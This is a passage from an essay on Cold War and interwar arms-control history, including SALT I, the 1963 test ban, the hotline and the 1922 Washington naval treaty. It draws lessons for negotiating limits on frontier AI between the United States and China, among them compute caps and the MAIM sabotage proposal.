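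| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | No limit; already deployed | No limit; none deployed |

The Soviet total of 1,618 is higher than the State Department's figure of about 1,500 missiles because it includes silos still under construction. A country could add submarine tubes only by retiring older launchers.

Nixon's staff knew that the numbers looked lopsided. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office predicted that critics would call the permitted defence of American silos "worthless" and complain that nothing had reduced the Soviet threat. But the United States was no longer adding missiles. According to the Atomic Archive history, it was fitting those it had with multiple warheads, which the agreement did not limit. A five-year freeze therefore stopped very little American construction but a great deal of Soviet construction. Time's *A New Approach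 to Arms Control* makes the same argument, adding that the American totals matched what the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks.

Both governments had limited what they feared in the other. The Soviets feared that American technology would produce a missile defence they could not match, and the treaty ruled one out. The Americans feared the steady growth in Soviet missiles, and the freeze halted it. The United States also kept its advantage in bombers and multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union kept its larger number of missiles and the heavier payloads some could carry.

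The Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) also records what the two delegations failed to settle. The Americans wanted a common definition of a "heavy" missile, because the agreement banned building new silos for heavy missiles or converting old silos to hold them. The Soviets refused, so the American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviets later deployed the SS-19, a missile well above the American threshold. Moscow also claimed the right to more submarines if Britain and France built more, and Washington rejected the claim.

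Each country monitored the other from outside, using satellites and other means, and neither admitted inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

### The price of leaving multiple warheads free

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs in 1972.

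During the talks, each government proposed a ban on MIRVs on terms that suited itself. The American version banned flight tests and deployment, which would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon the Americans had already tested. It also required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed flight tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up.

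Such a ban was hard to verify. An American paper in a National Security Archive collection argues that a ban on deployment alone would require highly intrusive inspection of warheads on their missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. It therefore suggests a supporting ban on tests, which the other side could monitor from a distance. But another document in the National Security Archive records that a government advisory committee thought the United States could monitor a test ban adequately, and noted that Washington had never offered one without on-site inspection. That makes it hard to believe that verification was the main obstacle. Nixon and Kissinger did not want to give up the American lead.

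Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how long the American lead in MIRVs would last. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* finds that the 1972 agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. In the full paper, the historian Kieninger argues that the two men underestimated the speed of the Soviet MIRV programme and gave Moscow a chance to overtake the United States. Soviet MIRVs entered service in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than American ones.

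This alarmed the Pentagon because an attacker with several warheads on each missile could destroy the other side's silos using only a fraction of its own missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the other side still has 500 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. A freeze on launchers would not prevent this. The real numbers were similar, since according to a Defense Department history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have wiped out the most accurate American land-based force in a surprise attack.

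By late 1974 Kissinger had negotiated a tentative limit of 1,320 missiles and other delivery vehicles with multiple warheads on each side. He told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk (2016) disputes this, saying that he and every other key participant knew warhead numbers would soar. If so, the failure to ban multiple warheads was a gamble, not an oversight. Either way, the United States chose a lead of about five years in multiple-warhead missiles over a ban that would have protected its own silos for much longer.

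Negotiators could easily repeat this with AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model, and points out that AI would keep improving under the cap because data and algorithms would get better. Computing power is easier to count than algorithms, just as silos were easier to count than warheads. The country with better algorithms might also prefer to leave them unrestricted, and might be just as wrong about how long its lead will last.

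### Parity, strength or competition?

The usual explanation for the 1972 agreements is parity. According to the Defense Department history, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity by the time of SALT I. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that arms control followed once the American advantage had disappeared, neither side could win a nuclear war, and further attempts to get ahead made deterrence less stable. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

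This fits Soviet behaviour well. Moscow refused to freeze its position in 1946 and refused partial limits in 1967, but accepted them once it had nearly caught up. But nobody could say exactly when the two sides were equal. One had more missiles and the other had more warheads and bombers, and according to the Atomic Archive history, negotiators found it hard to define equivalence. The Pentagon was still asking for a four-to-one advantage in 1971. Parity may have made a deal possible, but it cannot explain why both governments accepted the same limit on missile defence in April 1970.

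Others credit American strength. In 1967 Moscow would not set a date for talks. It agreed to hold them once Congress had backed Sentinel, and accepted low limits on missile defences after Safeguard survived in the Senate. On this view, Agnew's vote helped to secure the treaty. The dates fit, although the Soviet leadership had probably been considering talks for longer than the three days between the Sentinel vote and Gromyko's speech. The view is also plausible in principle, because if the Senate had killed Safeguard, Moscow could have seen American missile defences stopped without giving up anything.

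But by 1970 American officials were proposing low limits partly because they feared losing the next vote, which makes it harder to say they were negotiating from strength. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, had different aims from Nixon and Kissinger, who sought a deal as part of better relations with Moscow. A biography of Nitze covers these years in a chapter called *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*. Historians have few of the Soviet minutes that might show whether Safeguard worried the Politburo enough to change its position.

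Maurer offers a third reading, in which rivals use arms control to compete. Laird and Packard saw the ABM Treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready for a full defensive system, so they fought to keep a working site, permission to test, freedom to research new kinds of defence, and a withdrawal clause. Their opponents inside the government thought missile defence was inherently dangerous and expected the limits to be permanent. Both groups could support the same text because they expected different things to happen later. Laird and Packard's side eventually prevailed when the United States left the treaty in June 2002. In a later paper, *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021), Maurer predicts that great powers will go on using negotiations to promote their military advantages.

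The competitive reading explains the 1972 terms better than the other readings, especially the treatment of MIRVs. Its weakness is that it is hard to refute, because large governments nearly always contain officials who hope to gain from a treaty. Most of Maurer's evidence also comes from American files. He doesn't claim that advantage was the only motive, and argues that the treaty succeeded because it also served people who wanted stability.

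These readings conflict less than they seem to if we ask what each side could trade. In 1946 the Soviet Union could offer only to stop a bomb project that many Americans thought was years from success. By 1970 it was adding 200 missiles a year, and Washington badly wanted that to end. To get a deal, the Soviets needed a programme that the Americans feared, rather than equality in every weapon. The Americans also had a programme that the Soviets feared.

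### The American lead in AI in 2026

American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a 2026 estimate that Finke cites, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of six months in August. The gap in computing power is harder to measure but looks much wider. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity in its catalogue of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and both countries have built many more since, so the five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to late 2026.

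China is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. China already builds models like those the United States had last spring. But China has less computing power than the United States, so it has not reached the Soviet position of 1972. The closest match is 1967, when the United States was clearly ahead, the Soviet Union had the same kinds of weapons in smaller numbers, and both expected the gap to change.

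If the comparison holds, Beijing has a reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind, such as a cap on computing power at present levels. American officials who say they are negotiating from a lead have a reason to wait, as the Pentagon did whenever it thought Congress would pay for more defences.

The comparison is weakest on how much a lead matters. In 1967 the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities, so a few hundred more American missiles would not have changed much. China has no comparable protection if the United States reaches superintelligence first. Soviet planners could also count silos to estimate when they would catch up. A similar estimate is harder for China because its companies depend partly on chips that Washington can refuse to sell them.

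AI also advances faster than missile programmes did. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, more than four times as long as the present American lead in AI. The Interim Agreement let either side withdraw on six months' notice, which is nearly as long as that lead. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty, because the fastest construction of a major AI datacentre has taken about that long.

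Fear of losing will probably not get China a deal on equal terms while Washington expects to stay ahead. A Chinese programme that worried the Americans would give Beijing more to trade, as the new missile silos did for Moscow, but it would also speed up the race before any agreement.

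## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Over the next two weeks the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Within ten months they agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. If coming close to war can bring rival powers to negotiate, the effect should be easiest to see here.

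Khrushchev was acting from weakness, because the United States had far more missiles that could reach its rival's territory. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, although several advisers had urged him to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready to fire. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

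Kennedy and Khrushchev both had poor information. According to Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts*, more than a hundred tactical nuclear weapons had reached Cuba without American intelligence noticing. Messages between the capitals could take many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The president in AI 2027 bets on reaching a deal before a war turns nuclear, which assumes much better information about the other side than either government had in 1962.

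### Letters before and after the crisis

A test ban was already within reach before the crisis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) documents two draft treaties that the United States and Britain presented in August 1962. One banned all tests and provided for inspections, and the other banned all but underground tests. Moscow rejected both because it objected to foreign inspectors and monitoring stations. Yet shortly before the crisis Kennedy told Khrushchev, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that they were "within striking distance" of the narrower treaty, and proposed finishing it by 1 January. Khrushchev wanted a five-year pause in underground tests to go with it, but Kennedy didn't want to ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the two sides failed to agree on underground testing.

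Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to disarmament in the same letters that ended the crisis. In his reply of 28 October, which the State Department quotes, Kennedy suggested that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger", the two sides could make real progress, and he gave priority to a test ban and the question of nuclear proliferation. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he offered to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil.

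This is good evidence that the crisis mattered to Khrushchev, though a letter to a rival is also a way to bargain. Soviet negotiators had made the same concession before, accepting about three inspections a year, but they withdrew the offer late in 1961.

### Three inspections or seven

Inspections mattered because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials had at first wanted 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors they expected in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors. If inspectors chose among them at random, a single illegal test would have a 20% chance of being inspected under a quota of 20, 7% under a quota of seven and 3% under a quota of three. The chance of inspecting at least one of ten illegal tests would be about 89%, 52% and 26%. The real chances were better, because inspectors would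 pick the most suspicious tremors and newer American research had found fewer tremors than expected.

The two leaders also misunderstood each other. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from the 12 to 20 the Americans had requested earlier. Khrushchev considered his offer a "serious step in your direction" and would not go further. When negotiators met in New York in January, Kennedy had privately authorised his side to accept five, but the Soviets would not discuss more than three.

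By April the West was asking for seven inspections a year. In a joint letter, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested spreading a quota over several years. A newspaper report that month, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The joint letter also shows that the two sides disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the quota and leave the details for later, while the West wanted to know first how inspections would work.

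Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one" to the number of inspections, and that Western scientists wanted them in order to send in spies. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West valuable information about Soviet forces. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Soviet inferiority, which had helped cause the crisis, therefore also made inspections harder for him to accept.

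### The hotline

The two governments agreed on a hotline much more easily. Diplomats had raised the idea without success in 1958. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* records that in 1962, before the crisis, each side included better communication between leaders in its draft treaty on general disarmament. Moscow, however, would not separate the measure from the rest of its programme. On 12 December the United States proposed a link that did not depend on a wider disarmament agreement. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, surprising officials in Washington, who attributed the decision to the missile crisis. The two countries signed the agreement on 20 June, and the teletype line opened on 30 August.

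Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing of the hotline agreement "no coincidence", and the record supports this. The crisis had exposed a particular fault in communications, a proposal to fix it already existed, and Moscow dropped a condition it had insisted on a few months earlier. The hotline was a confidence-building measure that required neither side to give up any weapons. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

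Leaders later used the hotline to threaten as well as to reassure. Neither side used it in the tense weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, but during the war Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 20 messages over it. In one, Kosygin warned of a clash that could lead to a "grave catastrophe", and Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast.

### Ten days in Moscow

On 10 June 1963, in a speech published as *American University Commencement*, Kennedy announced new test-ban talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He still hoped for "early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty" (Kennedy 1963). Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had met Khrushchev secretly to help break the deadlock over inspections, influenced the draft. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

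On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that left out underground tests, an idea he had dismissed until late that spring. Kimball and Boese (2003) explain in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that this avoided the dispute over inspections. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, reached Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Members of the American delegation telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, whom they would have needed for a comprehensive ban, but nobody answered.

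The negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. ADST (2016), which collects American diplomats' recollections, links this speed to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, as had Kennedy and Macmillan in 1961. Buchleiter also credits the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Kennedy's administration set up in 1961, with helping to work out a limited ban that needed no inspectors. The Moscow talks could therefore focus on the remaining problems, such as when a country would be allowed to withdraw.

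To conclude the treaty, both sides gave up on banning underground tests. An official history, ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, explains that Washington thought seismic signals alone would leave too many events unidentified, while Moscow insisted that each country's own instruments were enough. The treaty allows underground tests if they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty 80 to 19.

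The 1963 test ban was binding and greatly reduced fallout, but it restricted where governments could test without limiting what they could build. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese write that removing the most visible tests also reduced public pressure for a comprehensive ban.

This problem appears to be more general in the bargaining model. With p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and a 0.2 risk of ruin, any deal that gives the leader between 0.59 and 0.89 of the prize is possible. If a hotline halves the risk, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.87, because both sides have less to fear from continuing without a deal. A simple safety measure is still worth having, but it may make a deeper agreement less likely.

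### How much credit the crisis deserves

*Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) argues that the nuclear powers had not been keen on a test ban and that the crisis made one "possible, even necessary". This understates how close they were to an agreement before the crisis. The narrower treaty already existed in draft, and Washington had been willing to sign something like it for years. Khrushchev made the last important change of position in July 1963, more than eight months after the crisis.

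Burr and Montford's documents suggest that China was another reason for that change. China was close to building a bomb and was quarrelling bitterly with the Soviet Union, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Kennedy hoped a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. He told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China denounced the treaty and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

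The treaty also came at a convenient time for the weapons programmes. The nuclear powers had conducted a record 178 tests in 1962. That July, Defence Secretary McNamara had advised Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead. He also advised that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

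The crisis probably led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It played a smaller part in the test ban, by improving relations and reviving the talks. The two governments still needed an existing draft treaty, a shared interest in restraining China and a way to avoid inspection.

Finke gives fear a larger role, citing a report that Kennedy saw at least a one-in-three chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war. Finke argues that beliefs like this led governments to accept intrusive inspections under later treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and soon after the crisis the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on four inspection visits a year.

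### The Soviet missile build-up

Many accounts of the crisis stress a different consequence, the Soviet missile buildup that followed. Soon after the crisis, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. In 1962 the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States. By the end of the decade it had nearly caught up with the United States.

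Kuznetsov's remark is weak evidence because it comes from an American diplomat's memoir published a decade later. The dates of the weapons programmes are more useful. Moscow authorised the heavy SS-9 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the lighter SS-11, which became its most numerous long-range missile, in March 1963. The crisis therefore did not start the Soviet effort to build a modern missile force. It may well have made that force larger, although most of the missiles entered service under the leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964.

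The Soviet Union was reluctant to limit weapons before catching up, as Ferguson (2026) also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The agreements of 1963 are compatible with that reluctance because neither the hotline nor the test ban stopped Moscow from building more missiles. Both governments had learned to fear an accidental war, and the Soviet Union, as the weaker power, had also learned how inferiority could hurt it. In the bargaining model, the crisis raised the risk of ruin but also made losing the race look worse.

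### Able Archer, 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

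Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. Buchleiter cites Simon Miles, whose 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't" argues that Warsaw Pact leaders did not seriously think the exercise was likely to be cover for an attack. American documents released in 2021 describe Soviet air units preparing to use nuclear weapons immediately. Both accounts can be true, since commanders may take precautions against an attack that their political leaders do not expect.

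Able Archer's effect on Reagan is also uncertain. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them nobody intended to attack. But in October he had watched a television film about nuclear war that he found deeply depressing, and he apparently did not learn of the reported Soviet alarm over the exercise until 1984. His concern about Soviet fear may therefore not have come from the exercise.

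The Soviet delegation left the missile talks in Geneva 12 days after the Able Archer exercise ended. In July 1984 the two countries agreed to add fax machines to the hotline, but FAS dates Reagan's proposal to May 1983 and the start of negotiations to August, both before the exercise. If there was a near-catastrophe in November, only one side knew about it at the time, so it could hardly have given both governments the same reason to negotiate.

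### Lahore and Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Their governments promised to warn each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents. Meanwhile, Pakistan's army was secretly moving soldiers to the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India discovered them in May, and hundreds of soldiers on each side died before Sharif agreed to withdraw in July under American pressure.

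Confidence-building measures were ready when the fighting ended, but the war did not lead to a new agreement. Many Indians concluded that Pakistan had used the Lahore meeting as cover. Pakistan's army overthrew Sharif that October, and in 2000 India raised its defence budget by about 28%. The promise to give notice of missile tests became a formal agreement only in 2005, after another military standoff, a ceasefire and a new round of talks.

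The outcome was better after an earlier crisis, in early 1987, when a huge Indian military exercise called Brasstacks brought India and Pakistan close to war. In December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites. But their leaders had already agreed to this orally in 1985, and the signing came within weeks of a change of government in Pakistan, so it is again hard to say how much the crisis contributed.

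### Agreement or rearmament

Before Cuba, crises had twice damaged the test-ban talks. In the spring of 1960, negotiators narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of an agreement at the Paris summit that May disappeared. In 1961, the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing during the crisis over Berlin.

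| Crisis | What was ready | How leaders understood it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, 1960 | A partial test ban, nearly complete | Moscow saw American spying | Talks stalled |
| Berlin, 1961 | Several test-ban proposals | A contest of resolve | Both sides resumed testing |
| Cuba, 1962 | A hotline plan and a limited test ban | A narrow escape for both | Confidence measure, then a limit; a Soviet build-up |
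| Brasstacks, 1987 | An oral promise not to attack nuclear sites | An exercise that could have led to war | Confidence measure |
| Able Archer, 1983 | A hotline upgrade | Alarm on one side at most | An upgrade already under negotiation |
| Kargil, 1999 | The Lahore measures | India saw betrayal | No new agreement; higher Indian military spending |

Negotiators also had a proposal ready in 1960 and 1999, so having one evidently isn't enough. The Cuban crisis differed because both leaders believed events had nearly escaped their control, and both stayed in office long enough to act on it. After the U-2 flight and the attack at Kargil, one government in each case mainly concluded that the other had deceived it. Khrushchev had lied to Kennedy about the missiles in Cuba too, but the measures that followed required little trust, because either side could easily tell if the hotline failed or if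 the other tested a bomb in the atmosphere.

A crisis can lead rivals to agree on ways to avoid an accidental war and also convince the weaker one to build more weapons. Such an agreement is quick and inexpensive, while the buildup can take most of a decade.

Buchleiter hoped in October 2022 that the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine might eventually revive arms control between the United States and Russia, and thought a deal more likely after a change of leader in Moscow. That change has not happened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

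### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

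Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, a government could escalate to open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance what would provoke them, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to be confident that nobody is making a secret bid for superintelligence.

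In the bargaining model, a believable threat of sabotage works much like a shared danger. If each side sees a 50% chance that sabotage will stop whichever project is about to win, the leader's minimum share falls from 0.75 to 0.35, so it can accept equal terms. A country with much less computing power could use this threat to make up for that weakness. But if the leader thinks it can protect its own project and puts the chance of successful sabotage at 10%, it will still demand at least 0.67.

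Threats of this kind work only if governments can detect what the threats are meant to prevent. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argued in 2025 that MAIM would need clearer limits on behaviour, and ways of detecting violations, before it could deter reliably. A missile site in Cuba was visible from the air, but a better training method may leave no sign outside the laboratory. AI research may also speed up gradually without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to supply much of the missing information.

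Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. A company can keep copies of its models in several places and resume work after an attack. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible. American officials considered military action to keep China from getting the bomb, but they let the 1964 test go ahead even though the United States was far stronger than China.

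The danger of escalation is at least as serious. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before a rival finishes building something, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The advisers who wanted to bomb the Cuban missile sites in 1962 proposed much the same thing, not knowing that tactical nuclear weapons were already on the island. Ferguson fears that if China believes it is vulnerable to an American cyberattack, it might act first by asserting control over Taiwan's trade and thus over the world's most advanced chip factories. He concludes that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1962, and it signed only agreements that left it free to catch up.

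MAIM could even make a negotiated limit harder to reach. To verify the limit, each government would need to know where the other's datacentres are and what runs in them, but a saboteur would want the same information. A government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would have good reason to hide its most important project or build it underground.

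## The cost of racing and the Washington naval treaty of 1922

Rival governments may also want to stop a race because it strains their budgets, even if neither fears a catastrophe. AI scenarios seldom include this motive, but it helped produce the Washington naval treaty of February 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleship fleets. The first three also promised to scrap dozens of ships, including some still under construction.

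### Three fleets and the money to pay for them

In 1916 the United States began a programme of 156 warships, including 16 capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. By the autumn of 1921 the shipyards had finished one of the 16, and the other 15 were between 4% and 86% complete. Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had the largest navy, but many of its ships were ageing. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Thomas Buckley cites an estimate that, if all three countries had finished their programmes, the ratio of their capital ship tonnage in 1928 would have been 10 for the United States to 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan.

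Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt. After the war it cancelled three new battle cruisers, hoping the United States would slow down too, but American construction continued. One admiral wanted a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships that would have cost £14 million a year to run. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that such spending would stop the economic recovery. Even so, by the winter of 1920–21 his government had reluctantly decided to build if another attempt at an agreement failed.

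Japan was under much more strain. In January 1921 an opposition politician, Osachi Hamaguchi, told parliament that the army and navy would take 760 million of the 1,560 million yen in the coming budget, 10 million more than all taxes would raise. *Naval Policy*, a newspaper report from that March, put the navy's share of "national income", by which it apparently meant state revenue, at a third in Japan, 10% in the United States and 6% in Britain. Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Budget* (1921) reported in October that a draft budget gave the navy 32% and the army 18%, and that the government doubted it could raise the money. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had designed the eight-eight fleet, but in 1919 he had told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States.

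The United States could best afford to race, but its voters wanted lower taxes. Buckley describes serious doubts in the government that Congress would pay to finish the ships. Senator William Borah proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan halve their naval building. According to Hansard (1921), the Senate had unanimously backed his call for talks by the end of May 1921, and a British member of parliament asked Lloyd George to halt new construction until the result was clear. In July, the Auckland Star's *Armaments Limitation* (1921) reported that the House of Representatives had also backed the call, by 330 votes to 4. President Warren Harding then invited the other powers to Washington.

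Debts and taxes had weighed on all three governments since the war, and British attempts to negotiate had failed in 1919. The main change by mid-1921 was that Congress, the legislature of the leading power, had turned against paying for the race. On the timing test, its opposition was the trigger and the debts were a background condition. Similarly, the Pentagon accepted strict limits on missile defence in 1970 partly because it expected to lose the next funding vote.

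### Hughes's offer to scrap ships

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921. Most delegates expected a speech of welcome, but he offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished and unfinished, and then listed the British and Japanese ships that should be scrapped too. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships in all. Hughes said the United States had spent more than $330 million on the 15 unfinished ships (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). He also proposed that nobody build a capital ship for ten years.

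| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons to scrap or cancel under Hughes's plan | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Capital ships kept under Hughes's plan | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Cap on replacement tonnage in the treaty | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Navy's reported share of state revenue, March 1921 | 10% | 6% | About 33% |

The caps are in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each.

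Hughes was offering to give up ships that Congress might never have paid to finish. The offer also had a domestic purpose, because a refusal would have helped the administration win money for the fleet. Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused and wanted a race, "then the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe that either Britain or Japan would accept. The naval historian John H. Maurer (not the Maurer who studied the ABM Treaty) compares the offer with Reagan's zero option, which some of its supporters also expected the Soviet Union to reject.

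Bruce Berkowitz, who has written on the limits of arms control, argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant because none of the three countries would have paid for the ships anyway. Maurer replies that Britain had decided to build, and that Lloyd George stayed at home partly because he doubted the conference would succeed. Before the conference opened, the British expected a deal that would let them build at least eight new capital ships, and the Japanese navy was considering smaller versions of its own plan. Maurer's argument is persuasive. Shortage of money made some agreement likely, but the countries could easily have agreed to build only a little less.

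### How codebreaking helped to fix Japan's share

Japanese naval planners wanted a navy 70% as strong as America's. They reasoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. A defender would therefore need about two-thirds of the attacker's strength, which they rounded up to 70%. American planners had made similar calculations, so they insisted on 60%. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, saw the American figure as a humiliation and a danger.

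Meanwhile the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army. On 28 November the bureau intercepted instructions from Tokyo to avoid any "clash" with Britain and the United States. The delegation was to ask for 70%, then 65%. If that failed, it could accept 60%, provided Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their defences in the Pacific. Hughes held out, and by mid-December Japan had agreed to 60% on roughly those terms.

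The Army thinks that knowing Japan's lowest figure gave the United States a powerful position. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, calls the intelligence "of mixed importance" but agrees that it helped the negotiators. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) argues that the cables mostly confirmed what Hughes already intended to do. The dates support this. On 27 November, the day before the crucial intercept, Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original ratio. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement, and Kato Tomosaburo had told reporters on 17 November that Japan should have "slightly greater than sixty per cent". The intercepts probably made it easier for Hughes to wait.

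Another cable in Markle's account is better evidence about cost. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, the resulting naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was refusing. He was writing privately to his own government before the outcome was known, so he had little reason to exaggerate to impress the Americans. Buckley's figures suggest that Japan would have had about 90% of American strength if the race had been completed, but Kato evidently did not believe Japan could complete it.

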